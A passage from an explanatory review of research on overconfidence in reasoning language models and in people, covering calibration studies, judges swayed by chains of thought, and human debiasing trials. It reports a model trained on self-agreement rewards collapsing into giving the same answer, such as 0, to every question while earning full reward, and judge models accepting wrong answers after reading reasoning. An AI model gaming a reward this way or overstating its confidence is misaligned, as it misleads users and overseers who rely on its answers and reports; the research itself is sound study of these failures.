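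Accuracy mostly stayed the same when models reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at high effort as at low effort but answered correctly about as often. GPT-5 gained a few points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, whose questions require several linked facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died), but gained nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA as its reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budget had often cut its reasoning short.

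Several models gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA at high reasoning effort than at low. The share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with open weights.

Most of the new errors came from questions that the models had previously declined, including 95% of those gpt-oss-20b made on SimpleQA. Grok-3 mini's wrong answers fell by 4.4 points, but 93% of the errors that disappeared became "I don't know" and only 7% became right answers. In both models, longer reasoning mainly changed how often they answered.

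A rise in wrong answers is stronger evidence of overconfidence when a model has been told to answer only if it is sure, because the extra answers are then harder to explain as guesses. Suppose a model gets 8 questions in 100 right at both low and high effort, but gives 20 wrong answers at low effort and 45 at high effort. At high effort it acts as if it is sure more often, but the share of its answers that are right falls from 29% to 15%. This argument doesn't apply to GPT-5 mini or Claude Sonnet 4, because they declined more than 80% of the questions under that instruction, so Zhao and colleagues gave them a prompt without it.

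Spending the extra computation on separate attempts reduced wrong answers instead. When Zhao and colleagues sampled 15 answers and took a majority vote, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell by about 8 points and o3-mini's by about 5. Accuracy again hardly changed, and most of the improvement came from the models declining to answer. A model that is guessing will often give different answers across attempts, and a vote can reveal the disagreement. Within one long chain of reasoning, each new step can build on the last guess, so extending the chain doesn't provide the same check.

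Yoon and colleagues also added the word "Wait" to make models reason longer, and found no consistent improvement in calibration. Most of the benefit to calibration seems to come from the reasoning that models produce before they stop on their own.

### Confidence in other people's claims

Scientists who write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change label many of their statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. For *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) hid the labels on 300 of these statements and had models predict them. People might cite the result in favour of the hypothesis, but it measures how well models predict the scientists' labels, which is not what the hypothesis is about.

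Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the experts' average confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a second dataset, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% as the budget rose to 320 tokens. That dataset covered substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

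The model predicted how confident the scientists were but gave no confidence rating for its own predictions. It could label a statement "very high confidence" even if it had low confidence in that label. On the cancer dataset, overestimating means rating a substance as more clearly dangerous than the experts do, which many people would call excessive caution.

The finding is still somewhat relevant to the hypothesis. A model that generates more and more reasons why a climate statement is true may overestimate the evidence for it, much as people take the amount of information that comes to mind as a sign that they are right. Longer reasoning would then worsen a bias in weighing evidence. A reader who trusted the model's label would also be misled, however confident the model was in it.

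Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently harms calibration, but accuracy did not fall steadily in their tests. On the climate statements, it was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the early gain may be noise. The drop is larger, but it is also the worst result among the many budgets they tried. The reported growth in overestimation occurs within the first 384 tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that, with budgets in this range, models from the same family often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. Some of the damage may therefore come from interrupted reasoning rather than too much reasoning.

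### Where wrong answers first appear

Zhao and colleagues also examined the chains of thought of gpt-oss-20b. In one example, the model had to say when a researcher received an honour. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", wrote that it could check the man's CV, though it had no way to do so, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

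Zhao and colleagues measured how far into the reasoning each wrong final answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. Wrong answers were also repeated more often in longer chains of reasoning, frequently with invented supporting details. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias.

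At high effort, the model proposed its wrong answer earlier as a percentage of the chain but later in tokens, because the high-effort chains on SimpleQA were more than eight times as long. If a low-effort chain had 100 tokens, the wrong answer would appear after about 46 of them. In a high-effort chain of 800 tokens, it would appear after about 138, or 17.2% of the way through. The reasoning after the wrong answer would grow more, from about 54 tokens to 662. The model therefore did most of its high-effort reasoning after it had proposed a wrong answer.

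A model could reason its way into a mistake under these conditions, but the analysis doesn't prove that this one did. It covers only wrong answers. If right answers also appear early in long chains and recur, the pattern may simply be typical of long chains. The errors also differ between the two settings, since many of the high-effort errors are on questions that the model declined to answer at low effort. The results also come from only one fairly small model.

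### Predictable changes of mind

The Martingale Score of He and colleagues measures something closer to talking oneself into a view. It is the slope that relates a model's change in belief to its starting belief. They applied it in 2025 to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models forecast real events, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and used a scientific paper's reviews to predict whether a conference would accept it. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supported the claim. Those estimates agreed fairly well with two people's ratings of a small sample, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72.

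With chain-of-thought reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score is the slope for a single step of reasoning. If a model starts at 80% on one opinion and 40% on another, a slope of 0.103 widens the 40-point gap to about 44 points after one step, and would widen it to about 65 after five if the slope stayed the same. With the forecasting slope, the gap would be only 48 points after five steps.

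A positive slope does not necessarily indicate overconfidence, since a model may be right to become more confident after a cautious first guess. The slope would also be positive if the model's first sentence were hedged only for politeness and its view never changed.

He and colleagues found that models with steeper slopes made worse forecasts. If the sharpening were justified, their forecasts should have been at least as good. When the slope was near zero, the typical Brier score was slightly better than 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by answering 50% to every question. At a slope of 0.04, it was worse than 0.25. The link remained after they allowed for differences between models and instructions. This is consistent with a model becoming more confident without learning anything. If an event really has a 50% chance, moving a forecast from 60% to 70% raises the expected Brier score from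 0.26 to 0.29.

For forecasts, this is good evidence against the innocent explanation, though it compares whole sets of answers rather than following individual ones. A more direct test would score the first and last beliefs in each chain against what happened. Contested opinions can't be tested this way. They produced the highest average slope, but a model is also most likely to begin with a show of balance when giving its view on them, so the innocent explanation remains plausible there.

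Random errors in measuring the model's beliefs could have made the effect look smaller than it is. If the judging model happens to rate an opening statement too high, its later ratings will tend to be lower, and the belief will seem to have moved back towards the middle. This lowers the measured slope. If such errors made up 10% of the variation in starting beliefs, a true slope of 0.10 would be measured as slightly below zero. The judge's errors probably carry over from one step to the next, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

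The score may not measure stubbornness cleanly. He and colleagues told some models to hold on to their initial beliefs, which should have raised the slope everywhere, but all three negative scores came from models given that instruction, on the scientific papers. Telling models to think critically barely changed the average slope, which was 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instruction.

### Why the results conflict

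The type of question explains much of the conflict. Long reasoning helped most where a model could work out something new, such as another subset that adds up to 62, and least on obscure facts, which a model can't work out if it hasn't learned them. But Yoon and colleagues also found better calibration on general knowledge, so the question type can't be the whole explanation. If a model tries several answers and none stands out, that can be evidence that it lacks the answer. Whether it then reports this seems to depend on its training and on what the experimenter asked.

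*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with questions that no amount of thinking could answer. It uses 1,404 pairs of simulated videos. One video in each pair shows the outcome of a physical process, such as where a falling ball lands, while the other hides the outcome behind a wall or ends before it happens. The test also includes unanswerable questions about the complete videos, such as questions about a ball of a colour that never appears.

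Given no hint that it could decline to answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 49% of the unanswerable cases with reasoning on and 34% with it off. Among versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the reasoning model recognized fewer (29%) than the ordinary one (38%). GPT-5 recognized 9% at medium reasoning effort and 10% at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, recognized 30% whether or not its reasoning budget was reduced.

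Pramono and colleagues attribute these differences to how each company trained its models to reason. That is plausible, though the model families differ in many other ways. Zhao and colleagues say one likely influence is that many benchmarks give no credit for saying "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Developers who train or select models by these scores will reward guessing, and longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find a guess.

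Instructions can reverse the effect of reasoning. When Pramono and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the Qwen3-VL reasoning model recognized 74% of the unanswerable cases, compared with 66% for the ordinary model. Under the earlier prompt, the reasoning model had sometimes expressed doubt in its chain of thought and then given a definite answer. So whether a model answers, which Zhao and colleagues counted, can be a poor guide to the confidence it would state if asked, which Yoon and colleagues recorded. A model could answer more often and also state its confidence more accurately.

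The remaining difference is whether the reasoning ended naturally or an experimenter cut it short or prolonged it. Yoon and colleagues' main results come from chains that ended naturally. Zhao and colleagues interrupted Gemini 2.5 with small budgets and added "Wait" to make other models continue past the point where they would have stopped. But forced length doesn't explain the largest increases in wrong answers, which occurred in OpenAI's models, where Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary effort setting. Results for the models that had to continue after "Wait" mostly fluctuated without a clear trend. Choosing high effort can therefore make a model more likely to give wrong answers even when its reasoning ends naturally.

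## Studies of how a model's reasoning shapes its confidence

Reasoning can make a language model much more likely to give a particular answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Answer-token probability is therefore a poor measure of confidence after a model has reasoned, but agreement across samples mostly stays informative. A model's stated confidence is harder to interpret because it is a better predictor of whether the model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right.

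### How a conclusion raises its own probability

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on pet breeds, general knowledge, mathematics and expert-level problems. They compared each model's answers with and without a chain of thought, and grouped them by whether reasoning had changed a wrong answer to a right one, changed a right answer to a wrong one, left a right answer right or left a wrong answer wrong. Answer-token probability tended to rise with reasoning in all four groups.

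They also tracked the probability of one model's eventual answer as it reasoned through the mathematics questions. This probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Some rise is unavoidable, because the researchers chose which answer to track after seeing the model's final answer. But useful reasoning should have raised the probability more for right answers.

Welch and colleagues call their explanation implicit answer conditioning. As the model reasons its way to a conclusion, its final answer becomes easy to predict from the text before it. If the model has concluded that a gap measures 3 inches, it will almost certainly write "3 inches" as its answer, even if the gap is really 2 inches wide.

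Their main score measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. They discard answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and see how fast the error rate falls. A score of 1 means the error rate falls as fast as possible, and 0 means it falls no faster than if answers were discarded at random. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the mathematics questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 64% to 70%, but the score for answer-token probability fell from 0.432 to 0.219. A version of the same model trained to reason was right 80% of the time, but its score was only 0.011.

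Worse ranking doesn't necessarily mean more overconfidence. The ECE of Qwen3-VL-8B's answer-token probabilities on those questions hardly changed (0.214 without reasoning, 0.224 with it). If most of that error was overconfidence, the model's confidence rose by about as much as its accuracy. The evidence that reasoning increased overconfidence is stronger for InternVL3-9B, whose accuracy fell from 64% to 63% while its ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Reasoning worsened the ECE of answer-token probability in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

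### Hiding the answer in the reasoning

To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues blanked out every mention of the model's answer in its reasoning, then recalculated the probability of that answer. As a control, they blanked out an equal number of random tokens. The table gives the ranking scores for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Reasoning available to the model | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
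| None | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| All of it | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer hidden | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens hidden | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On general knowledge questions, hiding mentions of the answer recovered about 94% of the ranking quality lost to reasoning, and hiding random tokens recovered much less. The answers stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the mentions were making the ranking worse. On mathematics questions, hiding the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss, perhaps because a written calculation can determine a number without stating it. Hiding random tokens made the ranking worse there, probably because it damaged the calculations.

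Confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer, even after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was correct. Question difficulty could explain this, but the result is still evidence against the idea that length alone inflates confidence. Answer-token probability rose with the number of times the answer appeared in the reasoning, even among wrong answers.

In a small experiment on 200 mathematics questions, Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer several times in one conversation, with all its earlier text in its context. After a single round, the probability the model assigned to its answer rose to nearly 100%. They write that the model was becoming more likely to repeat itself, but not more accurate.

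### Why separate attempts are more informative

Agreement across samples performed better. With ten attempts per question, reasoning improved the ranking score for agreement in all four models on general knowledge, mathematics and the expert-level problems. For Qwen3-VL-8B on mathematics, the score nearly doubled, from 0.345 to 0.684. Separate attempts can disagree when a model is guessing, as in Zhao and colleagues' majority votes.

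The exception was identifying pet breeds, where reasoning lowered the score for agreement in all four models (from 0.525 to 0.264 in Qwen3-VL-8B) and did little for accuracy in most of them. One possible explanation, which the experiments didn't test, is that recognizing a pet's breed depends mostly on how the model perceives the picture, so ten chains of thought that start from the same misperception can all reach the same wrong breed.

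Agreement, like confidence in Koriat's self-consistency model, measures reliability rather than correctness. Reasoning still lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of agreement in all 16 combinations of model and question set, including those with pet-breed questions.

Reasoning didn't systematically raise the models' confidence when the researchers asked them whether their answers were correct. This helps explain why Yoon and colleagues, who measured stated confidence, found that reasoning improved calibration. The probability a model assigns to its answer tokens and the confidence it states can move in opposite directions.

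### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what stated confidence measures. In the first stage, a model answers a question and rates its confidence without being told that another decision will follow. In the second, the model is shown its answer again and either lets it go to an imaginary user or replaces it with "I don't know".

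If stated confidence is an estimate of being right, it should predict correctness well. Kumaran used AUROC to compare how well confidence predicted the later decision with how well it predicted correctness. Across eight models, the AUROC for the decision was higher by 0.16 on average. The two AUROCs were nearly equal for answer-token probability in models that didn't reason first.

That difference doesn't prove much on its own, because a simple threshold could produce it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of ten answers, nine of them right, and 50% sure of ten others, five of them right. If it stands by an answer only when it is at least 70% sure, its confidence predicts every decision, giving an AUROC of 1. But its AUROC for correctness is only 0.74, because one of the confident answers is wrong and five of the doubtful ones are right. The difference of 0.26 is as large as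 any that Kumaran found in the non-reasoning models when they chose their confidence from a list of labels.

To test this rival account, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer-token probability could predict, then checked what the remainder predicted. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of being right, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither.

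This argument assumes that the noise in a model's confidence affects only its rating. If the model decides by comparing that noisy confidence with a threshold, the noise affects the decision too, and the remainder would predict the decision even though it is unrelated to whether the answer is right. For example, a familiar-looking topic might make a model too sure both when it rates its answer and when it decides whether to stand by it. The test can't distinguish this shared error from a separate readiness to commit. Either way, part of these models' stated confidence predicts their behaviour but carries little information about whether they are right.

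The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. The median difference between the two AUROCs was 0.16, not reliably different from the 0.13 in non-reasoning models, so a chain of thought did not remove the pattern or clearly strengthen it. Kumaran's check is weaker for these models because it uses answer-token probability to measure the evidence for an answer, and Welch and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning makes that measure unreliable.

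Kumaran then looked at activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. He used simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations from just after it had answered, before the prompt that offered it the choice of "I don't know". The classifiers predicted whether the model would choose "I don't know" with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the activations in a direction linked to low stated confidence, but not to low answer-token probability, made the model more likely to give up its answer. The link between stated confidence and standing by an answer is therefore more than a correlation, at least in this model.

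### Proposing the same answer again and again

Each time a reasoning model reaches a possible answer, it can stop or keep checking. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied these moments in three models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Between 84% and 89% of the chains of thought contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed it about five to nine times on average before stopping. At least half of the proposals made partway through were immediately followed by a word like "Wait" or "But".

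Most of this checking therefore ended with the same answer it started with. Some of it may still have been worthwhile, as rereading a proof can be. But Welch and colleagues found inflated probabilities for this kind of answer, one that appears eight times in the reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues studied what makes a model stop by having models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 at each proposal. They defined a "confidence direction" as the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings. Adding this direction to a model's activations made backtracking less likely, and subtracting it made backtracking more likely.

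A direction built from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones controlled backtracking as well as the confidence direction did, but hardly changed how confident the models claimed to be. Switching from subtracting it to adding it moved their ratings by about one point or less on the ten-point scale, compared with four to six points for the confidence direction. Confidence can thus lead a model to stop, but so can other things. Some chains ended with a remark that the model had already spent so long on the problem that it would go with its current answer.

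Adding a little confidence from the start of the reasoning shortened the chains by 8% to 20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Olmo 3's largest drop was on competition mathematics, from 80.8% to 75.8%. On average, waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens avoided most of the loss. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence made models skip backtracking when they needed it, much as the more confident internists in the diagnosis experiment asked for fewer tests. They caution that steering a model with this direction doesn't show how much the model uses it without steering.

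### Judges that read the reasoning

A chain of thought can also mislead a model that only reads it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had one model answer factual questions and asked another, the judge, whether it was sure each answer was correct. The judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning. The table shows how many of the wrong answers the judges accepted, calculated from the published shares of all answers.

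| Model that answered | Judge | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence, while weak ones are easily swayed by it. The second row is weaker evidence for this than it seems. After reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. It rejected more answers of both kinds, which helped because more than three quarters of all the answers were wrong. When the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted far more wrong answers.

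Part of the effect comes from how smoothly the reasoning reads. Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of answers with the original reasoning. It accepted 61% of the same answers when the researchers added true but irrelevant sentences to the start of the reasoning, such as one stating how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun.

In trials of people solving logic problems, hardly anyone switched to a wrong answer after reading an argument for it. The weaker models were less resistant, even in mathematics. On a set of competition problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Qwen3-8B accepted 53% of the wrong answers when they were shown without their reasoning and 84% when they were shown with it. GPT-4o accepted 1% and 9%, respectively. None of the models could reason before giving a verdict, so they may have been easier to mislead than models that work through the problem themselves.

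Tu and colleagues also had models judge their own answers immediately after giving them. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers this way. It accepted 61.7% as a separate judge that could read the reasoning, and 53.7% as a separate judge that saw only the answers. For this model, seeing the reasoning mattered more than having just written it, so a critic that reads a chain of thought before forming its own view is less independent than it looks.

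### Training a model to agree with itself

The clearest case of confidence rising while accuracy falls comes from training. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding answers that match a known solution. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) instead had a model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and rewarded those that gave the most common answer.

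On two of the three training sets, the model improved about as much as one trained on the true answers, roughly doubling its original accuracy on separate test problems. On the third and hardest set, it improved until about 400 to 600 training steps, then its accuracy collapsed just as its rate of agreement with itself jumped. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by the same answer to almost every problem.

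The early improvement makes sense because a majority vote is usually right more often than a single attempt. The later failure makes sense because nothing in the reward depends on the truth. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows this for a question with two possible answers and three attempts at each step. If the model gives answer A with probability $p$, the average push towards A is proportional to

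$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. A model that is right 60% of the time drifts towards always being right, and one that is right 40% of the time drifts towards always being wrong.

Taking more samples doesn't help on questions a model usually gets wrong. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three attempts is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. The wrong answer can also win by as large a margin as a right one would. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this error from errors caused by small samples, and note that a model generally can't detect it without outside supervision.

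A model can also end up giving the same answer to every question, which drift on individual questions doesn't explain. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science questions correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

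Ding traces this collapse into one stock answer to the parameters that all the questions share. A change that favours the stock answer everywhere earns reward on every question, while a change that affects a single question earns reward only on that one. With more training questions, the model takes longer to settle each one, which gives the stock answer more time to take over. In a small model, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

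The theory fits the experiments in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). According to Ding, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and consistently failed with 512 or more. He, Zuo and colleagues also tried rewards based on a model's certainty instead of its agreement with itself, and found the same rise and fall. All of these rewards strengthened whatever the model already favoured, so how long the improvement lasted depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy.

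Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. Checking the model against true answers to 1% of the problems let them stop training at the right time. Training also stayed stable when they took the majority answers from the original model instead of updating them during training, or when they used the easiest third of the problems, where the majority is more often right. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that supplying true answers where the majority was wrong substantially reduced the collapse.

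These models became less accurate while their confidence, measured by agreement, rose until it was almost complete, so they were overconfident in the ordinary sense. But the training changed the models themselves and rewarded them for agreement, neither of which happens when a model thinks longer about one question in an ordinary chain of thought.

### How far the likeness to people goes

A person who had just worked out that she needed 68.4 grams of sucrose wouldn't be sure that the answer was 0. The model's attempts agreed on 0 because agreement earned a reward, so in this case agreement is "confidence" only by definition. The near-certainty that Welch and colleagues produced by repeated answering has a similar problem. Answer-token probability measures how predictable the next words are, and a person copying out a sentence she had just written would be equally predictable, whatever she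 believed. The measure therefore differs from confidence in this respect, even though its rise resembles the rise in confidence with repetition in Norris's colour experiments.

Koriat's findings are a closer parallel. A model that makes the same mistake in every attempt looks certain for the same reason that people are sure of widely shared mistakes. In both cases, the correction has to come from something that doesn't share the mistake.

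Kumaran compares stated confidence in models with theories in which people construct their confidence after choosing, partly from cues such as how easily the answer came. The judges' preference for smooth reasoning would also fit these theories. But studies of people have typically not compared how well a confidence rating predicts a later decision with how well it predicts correctness, so people might show the same gap as the models, a smaller one, or none.

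Repeated checking looks similar in people and models, but the causal effects found so far run in opposite directions. People who keep checking a stove lose confidence in their memory of it. Cheng and colleagues found that lowering a model's confidence made it check more, but they didn't test whether checking more would lower its confidence.

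## Trials of ways to reduce overconfidence in people

Writing down why an answer might be wrong can reduce overconfidence without outside help, but the benefit did not appear in several later trials. Training with scored feedback has worked more consistently, but it may mainly make people less confident about everything, which helps only those who were overconfident to begin with.

### Writing reasons against one's own answer

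Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that confirmation bias makes people overconfident. In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. For ten more questions, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option before answering, which took about three minutes a question.

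Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, so overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. The Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Nobody told the participants whether any answer was right, so deliberation without feedback made them less overconfident, and the hypothesis can't hold for every kind of solitary thought. However, most of the reduction in overconfidence came from the rise in accuracy, which was not statistically significant on its own.

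The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. People first answered 30 ordinary questions. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for the answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

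Koriat and colleagues found that writing a reason for an answer made almost no difference, presumably because people look for such reasons anyway. Writing a reason against it significantly improved a calibration score, but the 2.2-point drop in overconfidence could have been due to chance. When people wrote one reason of each kind, the objection often just qualified the supporting reason. Many people found it hard to think of objections, and 11 of the 66 asked for reasons against their answers had to be excluded because they wrote mostly supporting ones.

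Later results were less encouraging. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, cite two papers whose authors had difficulty replicating the first experiment. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, a report on research from 1980 to 1983, describes another study in which giving reasons for and against an answer did not improve performance. In *Insightful or wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their own real cases. Some first listed reasons why they might not, but this didn't improve their calibration.

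Even where the technique works, it may do so because people who are repeatedly asked why they might be wrong conclude that the experimenter wants lower confidence ratings. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein avoided this problem in a study that Perceptronics describes. They showed some people a question with one possible answer and others the same question with two. The second group was less overconfident, although nobody had suggested they doubt themselves.

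Sieck and colleagues had people choose between two answers and then judge each one separately, as if it were the only answer they had seen. Someone might give 90% to Stratford as Shakespeare's birthplace and then 40% to London. Both can't be right, so the numbers are scaled to add up to 100%, which lowers Stratford to 69%. Separate judgements reduced overconfidence in both experiments. This suggests that people do neglect the other option. But the remedy is for questions that come with a list of answers, and a person wondering why her business is losing money has to think of the alternatives herself.

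### Considering the opposite and imagining failure

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) returned to the experiment in which people on both sides of the death penalty debate preferred the study that agreed with them. Telling people to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite largely removed the bias. In its review of overconfidence research, Perceptronics similarly found that warnings and higher stakes didn't help but a specific task sometimes did. The 1984 experiment supports a remedy for biased evaluation of evidence, which is one likely cause of overconfidence, but it didn't measure the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy.

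Gary Klein developed the premortem, in which people assume that their plan has already failed and explain why. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people explain an event differently when they treat it as certain, and that this certainty matters more than whether the event is in the past or the future. Asking people why their plan failed may therefore be more productive than asking whether it could fail.

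Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had students evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its strengths and weaknesses did. But nobody carried out the plan, so the study can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. A premortem could also lead people to abandon a good plan.

*Known Unknowns* (2015) describes a remedy that may be more selective, in which people list what they don't know about a question before rating their confidence. This reduced confidence on topics where they had been overconfident but not where they had been well calibrated or underconfident, and it worked better than considering the alternative. The effect may differ by topic because people who know a subject well have less to list. If so, the exercise draws on information about the limits of their knowledge, which an instruction to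 doubt themselves doesn't provide.

### When considering alternatives backfires

A forecaster who assigns a probability to every possible outcome has to think about outcomes she would otherwise ignore. Earlier researchers thought this reduced overconfidence, because the ranges implied by people's probabilities were wider than the ranges people gave directly. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected a flaw in that comparison. Someone asked to divide probability among eight boxes may put a few per cent in each, even if she considers some of the outcomes impossible. Her range would then look wider without her being any less confident.

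In ten preregistered experiments, everyone answered the same questions about confidence. In one, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then divided 100% among eight ranges of scores, from "6 points or fewer" to "43 points or more". Overall, people thought they had a 60.5% chance of coming within five points of the real score, but they did so only 37.7% of the time. Those who had divided up the 100% rated their chances about 4 percentage points higher than those who had gone straight to the confidence questions.

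In another experiment, 1,816 people estimated what percentage of respondents would prefer, for example, Thanksgiving to Christmas. As before, filling in the boxes raised their confidence by 4 to 5 points and made them no more accurate. This happened whether they filled in the boxes before or after making their best guess. The effect was absent in some other experiments, but the exercise usually increased confidence. Hu and Simmons also tried several ways of making people less confident, all of which failed or backfired.

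These experiments support the hypothesis more directly than most because people thought further about a question, received no new information, and became more confident without becoming more accurate. Random assignment and a comparison group rule out many of the alternative explanations that weaken the syllogism experiments. The researchers propose that allocating probabilities reinforces what people already believe. A person who puts 48% on one range and 8% on another has considered the alternatives, but she has also restated her original view in numbers.

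Another reason looking for objections can backfire is that they usually get harder to find after the first one or two, and people may take the difficulty as a sign that little can be said against their view. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) showed this with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. People who had to list ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently thought the actual outcome more likely than people who had to list only two.

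Difficulty in listing ten objections to an answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, because most people struggle to think of ten objections to anything. Suppose a woman is 70% sure of an answer and tries to list ten objections to it. She would fail 95% of the time if the answer were right and 90% of the time if it were wrong, so failing should raise her confidence only to 71%. If she mistakenly thinks she would fail only 40% of the time with a wrong answer, she will become 85% sure. Koriat and colleagues' first experiment may have worked partly because it asked people for as many reasons as they could find, without setting a target they could miss.

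### Averaging two of one's own estimates

Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had people estimate the dates of historical events, then suppose that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, consider what those reasons implied, and make a second estimate on that basis. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than the first alone, and the improvement was about half as large as the one from averaging the first estimate with another person's. Guessing again without these instructions helped very little.

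Suppose someone guesses that Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1890. She then thinks she may have had in mind the time when telephones became common, and guesses 1860. The right year is 1876, so her guesses are off by 14 and 16 years, but their average, 1875, is off by only one. Averaging works well here because one guess is too late and the other too early. If her second guess had been 1900, the average would have been 1895, which is 19 years off and worse than her first guess.

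If both guesses are unbiased and equally noisy, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical error of one guess and $r$ is the correlation between the two errors. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the typical error by only 3%. At 0.5, it reduces it by 13%. Making the second guess on different assumptions is an attempt to lower this correlation, but any mistaken belief that influences both guesses will survive the averaging.

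People's estimates can improve without their becoming less overconfident. The woman can tell from her guesses of 1890 and 1860 that she doesn't know the date to within a few years. If she had guessed 1890 and then 1891, she might have taken the agreement as confirmation, even though the same mistake could have produced both guesses.

### Asking people how confident they are

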